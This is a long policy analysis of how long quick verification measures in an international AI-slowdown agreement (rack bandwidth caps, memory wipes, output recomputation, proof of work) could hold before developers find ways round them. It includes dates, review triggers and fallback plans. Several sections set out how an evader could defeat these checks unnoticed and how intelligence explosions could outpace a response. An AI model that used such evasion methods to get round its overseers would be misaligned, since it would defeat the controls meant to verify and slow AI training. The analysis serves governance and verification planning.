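The US limit on how fast AI chips could exchange data is the closest match for a limit on training communication. Both the affected companies and the Chinese government had strong reasons to reduce its effect. About one month after the announcement, Nvidia had a product that met the limit, and within 12 months the US government had concluded that the limit didn't do enough to slow training. This suggests a range of 1 to 12 months from announcement to failure. The second version of the mining limiter gives a similar range of 3 to 12 months.

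The US rule was much more lenient than the proposed caps, so the match is far from exact. The rule allowed each chip to communicate at just under 600 gigabytes per second. The looser of the two caps would allow a whole rack 10 megabytes per second, about 60,000 times less than the rule allowed a single chip, and the tighter cap about 6 million times less (own arithmetic). Nvidia also needed only a slightly slower version of an existing chip, not a new training method.

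The range is therefore more relevant to the looser cap, where a developer would mostly have to extend existing low-communication methods. No case in the table involved closing a gap as large as the one remaining under the tighter cap, so that cap could last longer than 12 months.

For either cap, the analyst also has to subtract the notice period. The US rule took effect two weeks after its announcement, so the interval is about the same from either date. If governments announced a cap and then took a year to install it, a workaround that took 1 to 12 months would be ready by the time the cap took effect, and possibly 11 months before (own arithmetic). Any remaining holding time would come from the difficulty of using the workaround at scale without the verifier noticing. That difficulty can't be estimated from the chip case, because Nvidia didn't need to hide its workaround.

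## Turning the missing research into months

Clymer's guess of at least a year, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, seems to be the only published numerical estimate of how long the strictest measures could hold. It depends on how fast research proceeds and when the developer starts work, and changing either assumption can eliminate the whole year.

### Clymer's estimate of at least a year

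The estimate has three premises:

1. Any one of three strict measures would probably make training impractical with current algorithms. The measures are accounting for more than 95% of computation, wiping memory every few minutes, and cutting the leak through output checks to below 0.01%.
2. Developing algorithms that get round these measures would take at least a year, if it is possible at all, as long as AI systems aren't rapidly speeding up research.
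3. If the agreement starts during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, the estimate no longer applies.

Clymer thinks a year could be enough. Governments might need about a year to install the measures, so one year into the agreement they would have been working on verification for two years. By then they might be able to build more robust security into the chips.

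He looked into the question for about a week and first wrote his answer as a private document for people in the field. He does not derive the year from a list of research tasks or from past cases, so an analyst should treat it only as an informed judgement.

The first premise seems to overestimate two of the measures. Ordinary engineering may be enough to pass a 95% check on chip time. With a wipe every three minutes, a rack could use an 8-megabyte update more than half the time, even under the tighter cap (own arithmetic). The estimate of "at least a year" fits strict output checks best.

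Other researchers have views that bear on the estimate, but they don't give a number. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed halt would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, and they want it to last for decades if necessary. But their plan also gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips and restricts research, so their confidence doesn't apply to quick measures alone. They also warn that new development methods could make the halt less effective. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't soon limit training over the internet, which suggests a shorter time for the looser data-flow cap. The precedents also suggest a shorter time, since workarounds took between one month and about a year.

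### The conversion

Let W be the number of months that the missing research would take at normal speed, and let s be the actual speed of research as a multiple of normal. (This s has nothing to do with the slowdown on declared chips.) Then

time needed = W / s

If the speed changes along the way, the developer finishes when the speeds of all the months so far add up to W. For research that starts at normal speed and doubles in speed every d months, this gives

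time needed = d × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / d)

With W = 12 and d = 6, the result is about 7.5 months.

| Missing research (W) | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 | 12 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 24 months | 48 | 24 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 36 months | 72 | 36 | 18 | 14.2 |

*Months needed (own arithmetic).*

When research is accelerating, the time a measure gains grows more slowly than the amount of research needed to evade it. Tripling the missing research from 12 to 36 months less than doubles the time needed, because the developer does most of the extra work when research is fastest.

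AI assistance rarely speeds up every part of a project equally. Suppose 12 months of research consist of 8 months of thinking and programming and 4 months of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI systems double the speed of the thinking and programming, the project takes 8 months, so s is 1.5. If they make that work ten times faster, the project still takes 4.8 months, so s is 2.5 (own arithmetic). Learning to use a method undetected may not speed up at all, since the developer has to wait to see how the verifier reacts. It is better to estimate that time separately and add it at the end.

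An analyst also has to be clear about what "normal" means. Researchers were already using AI to write code when Clymer made his estimate of a year, so the estimate presumably includes that help. Dividing it by a speedup measured against research without AI would count some of the help twice.

### When the clock starts

Clymer counts the year of installation as preparation time for governments, but the developer can use it too. If the missing research takes 12 months and the developer begins when the governments announce the measures, it finishes on the day they take effect. With N months of notice,

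holding time left = W / s − N, or zero if this is negative

With a year's notice, a measure that takes 24 months to defeat at normal speed has 12 months left when it takes effect, or none if the work goes twice as fast.

The notice period is also the best time for a developer to do this research, because it can still run experiments on all its chips and train new models to help. If research speed doubled every six months during that year, the developer would complete about 26 months of normal-speed research before the first inspection (own arithmetic).

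Evasion research should accelerate more slowly once the agreement takes effect. An inference-only agreement freezes the approved models, so better AI researchers can come only from hidden training or from better ways of using existing models. But a developer can still ask the approved models to help design a low-communication training method, and the request may look like any other programming job. The speed of evasion research under the agreement therefore depends partly on how capable the approved models are.

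An analyst might start the clock later than the announcement, because a developer may not know which cap or wiping interval the parties will settle on and may not want to assign its best researchers to evading an agreement that might never come into force. The clock could also start earlier, because the proposals and much of the research on low-communication training are already public. The simplest way to handle published work is to leave it out of W. The head start then covers only the developer's own research, and the analyst doesn't subtract the same progress twice.

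### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies and their staff. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the August 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code for its products. This has made its research significantly faster, but Anthropic does not yet believe it is twice as fast as it would be without AI. The share of work done by AI is therefore a poor guide to how much faster research becomes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that delegating work to AI is speeding up development, but that AI systems cannot yet design and build their successors unaided.

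*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other figures. They range from less than twofold to eightfold, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 times | Speed of Anthropic's research as a whole | Anthropic |
| 1.4 to 2 times | Productivity of technical workers | The workers, in a survey |
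| About 4 times | Productivity of Anthropic's staff | The staff, in a survey |
| About 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day since 2024 | Anthropic |

The two highest figures are the least useful for estimating s. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They add that research output rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs computing power as well as labour. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

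Independent measurements don't yet show a general acceleration. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in the growth of AI capabilities as of August 2026, but that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest its Mythos models started a steeper trend. A speed-up in research might take a while to appear in benchmarks because they test only finished models.

#### Tasks where AI helps most

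A single value of s may be right on average but wrong for some measures. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little effort, such as in making inference faster, and less where it takes a lot, such as in designing a new kind of model. Anthropic's experiments are consistent with this. In one task described by IFP, AI systems had to speed up the training of a model, and Anthropic found that its systems now clearly outperform humans given the same amount of time.

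A developer can defeat a check on chip time with faster inference software. A program can measure the speed of new software in minutes, so AI systems could try thousands of variations. Some of these gains are limited. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the chip better. But even a small undisclosed gain is enough to defeat a 95% check.

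New methods of low-communication training are slower to test, because researchers have to train a model for some time to see whether its quality holds up. AI systems might still shorten the search for ideas. In another Anthropic experiment that IFP cites, AI systems worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. The result comes from one problem in a company's own test, so it doesn't show that an AI system could invent a new training method in a week.

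#### Whether research could start to accelerate by itself

The third premise of Clymer's estimate excludes an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues examine a weaker condition, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model, this happens if

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

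They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

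Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. If it less than doubled, as Anthropic says of its research as a whole, the gain was below 4.5% per point (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research is probably not accelerating by itself yet, but the effect of AI on research seems to be growing. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

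A measurement taken at signing may not hold for the length of the agreement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a different model, which compares how strongly AI feeds back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In this model, improvements can begin to amplify one another before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast without such amplification, so a high value of s doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

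Forecasters have treated a large acceleration as possible but unlikely. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. These forecasts are more than a year old and concern AI progress as a whole.

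For an agreement announced in late 2026, a range of 1 to 2 for s seems reasonable, with 3 as a stress test. For a developer whose AI systems lag behind the best American ones, s should be nearer to 1. The range would no longer be safe if credible evidence showed a leading company's research running at more than twice its normal speed.

### How restrictions could slow the research

Values of s below 1 are also possible, because an agreement that restricts training also restricts experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power researchers used to develop 36 advances that went into pre-training the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting each project to the computation used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the advances, as would limiting each project to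 eight H100 chips.

If all the advances were equally valuable and researchers couldn't adapt, losing half of them would stretch 12 months of research to 24. Barnett expects such caps to have a smaller effect, because researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully. But his figures also understate how much compute research needs, since they leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests at larger scale. The compute needed for new advances is also growing. If past trends continue, the typical advance in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and caps below that level might slow progress more.

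The study covers only pre-training, and Barnett leaves low-communication methods such as DiLoCo to future work. The closest example in his data may be ZeRO, a 2020 method for dividing the training of a model among many chips. It took negligible computation to develop but needed the hardware equivalent of about 50 H100s (own arithmetic from his figures). Someone developing a new way to connect machines may need many chips at once, if only briefly. That would be a problem for a small group limited to 16 chips, but not for a state with a hidden cluster.

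A calculation from research budgets gives a much larger slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes to researchers' pay. Suppose that the other two thirds pays for experiments, and that these shares also measure how much each input contributes to research. A developer that kept all its researchers but only 5% of its chips would do research at 0.05^(2/3), or about 14%, of its former speed. Twelve months of research would then take more than seven years (own arithmetic). The real effect could be larger or smaller, because nobody has established how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power.

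This slowdown applies to a company's research as a whole. Evading one measure is a much smaller project, and a developer could give it priority on the hidden chips. If China hid 5% of its compute, it would have roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 100 experiments at once on 1,000 chips each. For a state with that many hidden chips, s probably wouldn't fall far below 1. Half speed is a more plausible assumption if the verifier can limit hidden chips to a few thousand and also prevent experiments inside declared racks.

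#### Bans on research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers the parties' ability to verify the agreement. The second category would include much of the work an evader needs. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several forms of verification to enforce the ban.

A ban would do more to stop open research than to stop a secret government project. Companies and universities would no longer publish better low-communication methods, so an evader would have to develop them itself, which increases W. A secret government project might need only a small team and some hidden chips, but it would still have to recruit people with the right skills, and any of them could report it.

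The ban's scope would also be hard to define, because ordinary developers have commercial reasons to research how to train models with fewer rollouts and smaller updates. If the parties ban all of this research, they lose useful improvements to permitted services, but allowing it means that other people will do some of the research an evader needs.

#### Requirements to publish research

Under the plan in *AI 2040*, the parties would disclose research instead of banning most of it in advance. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes this "total research transparency". Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and designs for new models, and anyone could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would remain secret. If the parties disliked a line of research, they could discuss it and agree to ban it.

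Transparency would make such a ban much easier to enforce than it would be today, because researchers at rival companies could see a violation and point it out immediately. Verifiers would also learn of a promising method early, perhaps years before anyone could use it at scale. But an evader would learn of it at the same time, so transparency could also shorten the time it takes to conceive a method. It also wouldn't reveal an undeclared laboratory.

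Planned Obsolescence strongly favours the idea but doesn't expect governments to adopt it in full. Companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. A more limited system of outside audits seems more likely. An analyst shouldn't assume a slower s because of transparency unless the agreement provides for it.

### Why holding times do not add up

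Suppose that three measures would each take 12 months to defeat. A developer that puts a separate team on each one can defeat all three in 12 months if the teams work at the same time and don't delay each other. The combination then holds for as long as the measure that takes longest to defeat. Its holding time gets closer to the sum, 36 months in this example, only if the developer has so few researchers or chips that it has to work on the measures one after another.

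Some measures would also fail together because the same advance weakens them. The most important example is a method for storing a large improvement in a very small model update, which would be quick to deliver and take up almost no extra memory.

| Advance | Measures it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Much smaller model updates | Data-flow limits, memory wipes, proof of memory |
| Learning from far fewer or shorter rollouts | Output recomputation, data-flow limits |
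| Undisclosed faster inference software | Proof of work |
| More efficient training on hidden chips | All of them, because none applies to hidden chips |

Shared causes matter when an analyst combines the probabilities that different measures will fail. If two measures each have a 20% chance of failing within a year, the chance that both fail is 4% if the causes are unrelated, but 20% if a single advance would defeat both (own arithmetic). Faster AI-driven research also makes the measures more likely to fail together, because it shortens the time to every advance in the table.

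Combining measures still helps when an evader needs different advances to defeat them. A developer with very small updates could get a forbidden model into a rack despite data-flow caps and memory wipes, but it would then need to get the rollouts out. A strict output check would prevent that until the developer learned to train on very few rollouts. Caps and wipes are a weaker pair because very small updates can defeat both, although using both forces the developer to make its updates smaller than a cap alone would.

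### A range for each measure

The ranges below assume research runs at one to two times normal speed. The shortest time in each range is the low value of W at double speed, and the longest is the high value at normal speed. The values of W are judgements based on how far published methods fall short. Clymer's year is the minimum for strict output checks, and the precedents are a guide for the looser cap.

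| Measure | What an evader still needs | Missing research (W) | Months from announcement | Months left after a year's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s cap | Existing savings combined across many more racks | 3–12 months | 1.5–12 | 0 |
| 100 KB/s cap, against improving an approved model | Useful updates of a few megabytes | 6–18 months | 3–18 | 0–6 |
| 100 KB/s cap, against training a new model | 90 to 900 times less data | 18–48 months | 9–48 | 0–36 |
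| The same cap with wipes about once a minute, against improving an approved model | Even smaller updates that still work when they arrive late | 9–24 months | 4.5–24 | 0–12 |
| Output recomputation with a leak below 0.01% | Learning from about one rollout in 10,000, or much shorter rollouts | 12–36 months | 6–36 | 0–24 |
| Proof of work at 95% | An undisclosed speed gain of about 5% | 0–6 months | 0–6 | 0 |
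| Proof of memory above 99% | Rollouts that need very little unexplained memory | 6–24 months | 3–24 | 0–12 |

*W is the author's own estimate; the other figures are own arithmetic.*

Each row assumes that the measure works as specified from the first day. This is a strong assumption for exact reruns, which nobody has tried in a working data centre. It is also a strong assumption for memory wipes, which add nothing to the cap if even a gigabyte in a rack is left unwiped.

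The ranges leave out the time a developer needs to learn to use a method without the verifier noticing. A zero in the last column therefore means the method could be ready when the measure takes effect, though cheating might begin later. The upper ends are less certain than the lower ones because some of the advances may be impossible. In that case, the measure would hold for as long as hidden chips remained too weak to matter.

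After a year's notice, the lower end of every range is zero, even for the strictest measures. Faster research would lower the upper ends too. At a research speed of 3, the longest time for strict output recomputation falls from 36 months to 12, so none is left after a year's notice.

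## Choosing the length of the agreement and replacing its measures

Governments would rely on the quick measures only until sturdier ones were ready. The central plan is to install simple checks first, build more robust equipment while they hold, and switch over before anyone can get round them. This works if

time until the replacement is in service ≤ time until a method of evasion is ready

with both times counted from the announcement. If the replacement takes 30 months and the evasion method takes 24, the data centres have no effective check for six months.

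The cautious approach is to plan on the early end of each measure's range. After a year's notice, that end is zero for every quick measure, so this approach would never let chips run on those checks alone. Governments that want to keep their AI services will probably plan on a middle figure and prepare to act quickly if it proves wrong.

### When sturdier measures could be ready

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer suggests that governments might be able to build general-purpose security features into chips after about two years of work. He also came to think the quick measures were feasible on short notice.

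Readers of his post gave further reasons for optimism about output recomputation. One pointed out that honest rounding differences affect about 1% of the tokens in an answer. An answer from a different model would contain many more mismatches, so the verifier could reject the whole answer. The same reader thought that simple methods might reduce the leak below Clymer's threshold of 0.01%.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate how soon different measures could be ready. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. A more advanced option is a secure processor beside each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think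 engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect the vast majority of the other approaches to need years of research first.

That estimate dates from November 2024, but its two years begin only when someone funds the work. If work had started at once, they would have ended in late 2026. IFP wrote in 2026 that most promising verification technologies still hadn't become working prototypes.

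In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues compare how ready six layers of verification are, but they give no development times. Three layers depend on people and need relatively little preparation: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three are network taps, sensors such as power meters, and security features inside the chips. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the agreement wouldn't have to end if one layer failed.

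| Measure | When it could be ready | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | At once | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
| Removing fast cables and capping the rest | Within a year | Clymer |
| The monitoring technology in *AI 2040* | 1 to 2 years | *Introducing Plan A* |
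| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | Under 2 years, plus fitting | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| General security features in chips | Possibly after 2 years | Clymer |
| Purpose-built monitors and a jointly verified data centre | A few years | *Verification for International AI Governance* |

The estimate of one to two years comes from a blogger's summary. He may know the field well, but he is not neutral, because he has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology.

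Clymer's two-year timeline for chip-level security looks optimistic for full protection, because a feature built into new chips does not protect the ones already in data centres. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. At that rate, chips without the feature would provide 20% of total compute one year after secure chips started shipping and 4% after two years (own arithmetic). If the agreement also stopped the number of chips from growing, the old ones would remain a large share until someone replaced them.

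One possible replacement measure doesn't depend on how training works. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit checks a digital licence before letting the chip work, and a fresh random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits on every chip. The off-switch can't show what a chip is computing, so the parties would still need other evidence to decide when to withhold a licence. A state that distrusts foreign chips would also have to trust that the circuits worked as described.

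Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace reruns on trusted machines. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, recent progress makes it increasingly plausible that developers could prove the outputs of frontier models in real time within the coming years. The report gives no firm date, so a schedule shouldn't depend on the proofs.

### How long a slowdown people want

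Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seeks an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement has no end date and would continue until developers could build superintelligence safely.

Quick measures alone could cover a year or two if the more favourable estimates are right. Strict output recomputation, for example, has between 0 and 24 months left after a year's notice. In a ten-year delay, quick measures could cover at most the first part, and later equipment would have to cover the rest. Suppose that quick measures last one year and each later generation of equipment lasts three. A ten-year delay would then need three handovers. If each has a 90% chance of going to plan, there is a 73% chance that all three do (own arithmetic with invented figures).

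Hidden chips also limit how long an agreement can hold. If a developer hides 5% of its chips and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, those chips can match the frontier from the start of the agreement after 2.7 years, even if the checks on declared chips are perfect. Making an agreement last a decade therefore depends at least as much on finding hidden chips and slowing research as on the measures in data centres.

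An open-ended halt still needs a limit on how long the parties accept each check, because the equipment will age. It helps to keep this limit separate from the length of the agreement. If the whole agreement expires, a developer can start training openly the next day. If only the permission to run chips under the old checks expires, the ban on training stays in force and the chips must stop until the replacement is working, which gives everyone a reason to finish it on time.

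### A dated schedule

The following schedule is for strict output recomputation combined with a cap of 100 KB/s per rack. It assumes that:

- the missing research takes 24 months at normal speed, the middle of the range of 12 to 36 months;
- the developer starts that research on the day of the announcement;
- the quick measures take 12 months to install;
- the replacement takes 18 months to develop and three to install, which is optimistic for a large number of data centres.

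| | Original plan | Installation slips six months | Research speed doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Quick measures take effect | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| First review | 1 April 2028 | 1 October 2028 | 1 April 2028 |
| Replacement in service | 1 October 2028 | 1 April 2029 | 1 October 2028 |
| Evasion method ready | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
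| Written expiry of permission to use quick measures | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |
| Holding time of quick measures | 12 months | 6 months | 0 |
| Time without an effective check | None | 3 months | 9 months |

*Own arithmetic. The second case assumes that the same engineers install both sets of equipment, so the replacement slips too.*

In the original plan, the replacement is ready three months before the permission expires on 1 January 2029. If it slips by six months, the chips stop on that date and customers lose their services until April, although the parties can foresee this three-month gap.

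Faster research is more dangerous because it gives the verifier no visible warning. The evasion method is ready on the day the checks begin, three months before the first review and a year before the written expiry date. The data centres keep running, and the verifier keeps getting reassuring results from a check that may no longer work. The parties should therefore hold a review just before the measures take effect, using the latest evidence on research speed.

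If research doubles in speed only on the day the measures take effect, the developer has already done 12 of its 24 months of work and finishes the rest in six months. The evasion method is then ready on 1 July 2028, three months before the replacement.

AI could speed up the verifier's work as well. If it also halved the 18 months of development, the replacement would be ready after 12 months and the gap would disappear. Software development could speed up that much, but building devices, shipping them and testing them against attackers would probably speed up less.

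Installing the quick measures sooner helps only partly. If installation took three months instead of 12, the checks would protect the agreement from 1 April 2027 until the end of the year, even with research at double speed. A nine-month gap would remain before the replacement arrived. To close it, developers would have to start work on the replacement nine months before the announcement, when there might be no agreement to justify the cost.

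### What should trigger an early review

The parties need to agree in advance on what would trigger an early review. Otherwise, they will be arguing about whether to hold one when a review is most urgent. A useful general rule is to call a review whenever the estimated date of evasion falls within three months of the replacement date.

Published training advances change the estimated evasion date. Suppose a paper published six months after the announcement removes half of the 18 months of research still needed. The evasion date then moves from month 24 to month 15, six months before the replacement is due (own arithmetic). The most relevant results would be large improvements from updates of a few megabytes, or useful training on a tiny share of rollouts. A small experiment might justify a review but not a shutdown.

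**Failed red-team tests** give more direct evidence. A red team tries to defeat a system so that its designers can repair it. It might free 5% of a rack's capacity without the verifier noticing, or send out more hidden data than the agreement tolerates. A cheating state can practise on a private copy of the equipment, so the verifier's red team also needs continuous access to a copy. A successful attack should lead to an immediate review, even if no one has seen it used.

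Unexplained capacity can have innocent causes. An honest developer's software may run slowly, or customers may suddenly change how they use a model. A single day when the share of capacity accounted for falls below the agreed level shouldn't count as a violation. But if the share stays below that level for several weeks, the developer should have to explain the shortfall or switch off that much capacity.

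**Rising recomputation error** is easier to quantify. Suppose that during testing one exact rerun in 100,000 fails for innocent reasons. At 32,000 reruns a day, the verifier would expect about two failures a week. If the failure rate rose to one in 10,000, it would expect about 22. An alarm set at ten failures a week would almost certainly catch that increase, and would give a false alarm less than once a century (own arithmetic, assuming failures are independent).

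Failures won't always be independent. A comment on Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that any software update can silently break exact reruns. One faulty update could cause thousands of mismatches in a day. The verifier should compare servers that have received the update with ones that haven't, and rerun the failed records with the previous software version.

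Cankaya argues that the parties must agree on a procedure that requires more disclosure at each stage and reliably ends by finding either a fault or deliberate cheating. He cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The procedure could start with a second rerun, move to the server's full records, and end with a joint inspection of the hardware. Each stage needs a deadline, because a developer could otherwise use the investigation to stall.

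One critic found this kind of detail missing from the AI Futures Project's scenario, objecting that it explains how each country could destroy the other's data centres but not how they would settle disputes before doing so. In nuclear deterrence, the critic argues, radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas with AI the alarm might be a disputed opinion from a panel of experts. A member of the scenario's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on having none. He also invited better proposals. Numerical triggers would provide part of what the critic wants, but governments would still have to decide what to do once a trigger was met.

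### Fallbacks that don't depend on training methods

If a review finds that a check has failed, the parties need a fallback they can use within days. It should rest on different assumptions from the failed check, since a new training method might defeat several technical measures at once.

Switching off chips is the most dependable option, because inspectors can confirm it whatever algorithms the developer has invented. If checks no longer slow training, switching off 95% of the declared chips would cut their total training capacity as much as a 20-fold slowdown would (own arithmetic). The parties could keep the remaining 5% running for the services they consider most important.

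This would still be very expensive, and IFP considers it close to the current situation. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. It warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

Technicians from both sides could also set up a smaller number of servers together. If one pair of technicians can install two eight-chip servers a day, fifty pairs would need 125 working days to install 100,000 chips (own arithmetic). They would therefore have to start long before the quick measures failed. Joint installation lets both sides control which software is first put on the machines, but it works only if the site stays guarded and both states accept the risk of sabotaged chips.

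Whistleblower programmes may expose a hidden site as well as misuse of a declared one. If 100 people work on a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 63%. With 20 people, it is 18% (own arithmetic). Real chances would depend on how the state chose its staff and what it threatened to do to them. Baker and colleagues also consider the effectiveness of these programmes unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

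One of Clymer's readers suggested that inspectors could read companies' internal documents and that governments could ban new model releases. A release ban would reduce the commercial reward for secret training, but it wouldn't stop a state from using a secretly trained model for its own purposes.

### When a breakdown moves faster than the response

A longer agreement may also make its own failure more dangerous. Tom Davidson raises this problem in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the *AI 2040* plan. The plan pauses AI software progress from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder that the parties pile up while holding back a fire.

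He uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. Algorithms that the parties had published but banned would increase the danger, because a defector could start using them immediately.

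The same calculation applies to shorter agreements. If compute grew fivefold a year, an explosion would be about three times faster after one year and nearly ten times faster after two (own arithmetic). By then, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about five or six weeks. A verifier that reran records every day might notice the first signs in time, but a month-long investigation would leave very little time to act.

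The plan is meant to make cheating self-defeating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

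Davidson doubts that this would work fast enough. A defector could secretly disable the shutdown system, copy its model weights elsewhere and prepare to defend its buildings. He worries most that the other government might choose not to respond. Destroying the defector's chips would invite retaliation against its own, with enormous economic losses on both sides, so that government might decide to race instead. To make the threat reliable, the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could by then make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually carry out the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then trigger the attack.

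Licences that expire every day, as Petrie's off-switch would allow, might be a less drastic way to shorten the delay. The chips would stop unless both governments renewed the licences, so neither would have to order an attack. Daily licences wouldn't help if the defector had already disabled the switches, and governments would face strong political pressure to keep renewing them.

Davidson acknowledges that growing the stock of chips has a safety benefit. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. His alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. He accepts that better software is more likely to leak to hidden projects. This is a serious problem for an agreement already at risk from hidden chips, because every gain in efficiency makes those chips more useful.

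Davidson leans towards the software approach partly because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later if they need them, but they would struggle to destroy valuable ones. He is still sympathetic to the plan overall, and he thinks his objection matters less to anyone who already expects an uncontrolled explosion to be fatal. It also matters less for a one- or two-year agreement that freezes the number of chips. The analyst should ask how much compute will have accumulated by the expiry date, and whether the parties could respond in the time remaining.

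### Preparations in 2026

Some of the equipment in the schedule now exists as prototypes. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the Token-DiFR family of output checks on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is also working on tap design, power analysis and memory wipes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype bandwidth limiter for a single tray of chips, and that both Amodo and another company, Ulyssean, have built prototype taps.

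The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed for attacks on verification equipment, using racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. According to Amodo Design, a government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These results could provide the red-team trigger described above, since an analyst could count how many months passed before the team defeated each measure.

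The overall pace is less encouraging. *Fides*, an independent open-source project, describes a status report in which Amodo graded 17 strands of work needed for taps and recomputation. *Fides* lists four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one number is wrong or two categories overlap. If the account is roughly right, most of the work was not progressing as planned.

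IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that optimistic. It proposes a consortium of government, companies and charities to set goals, fund teams and share hardware. Access to chips is a major obstacle, because a complete rack can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. By comparison, 1% of the price of a data centre with 1,000 such racks would be about $30 million (own arithmetic).

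The consortium would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious, teams would receive small clusters, sign mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. This would test the hardest part of the holding-time estimate, how long a developer needs to learn to use a method without the verifier noticing. IFP also wants a pilot data centre that inspectors could verify completely. These projects were recommendations when IFP published them, so a schedule shouldn't depend on their results until governments or donors have funded them.

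In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP recommends that the government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

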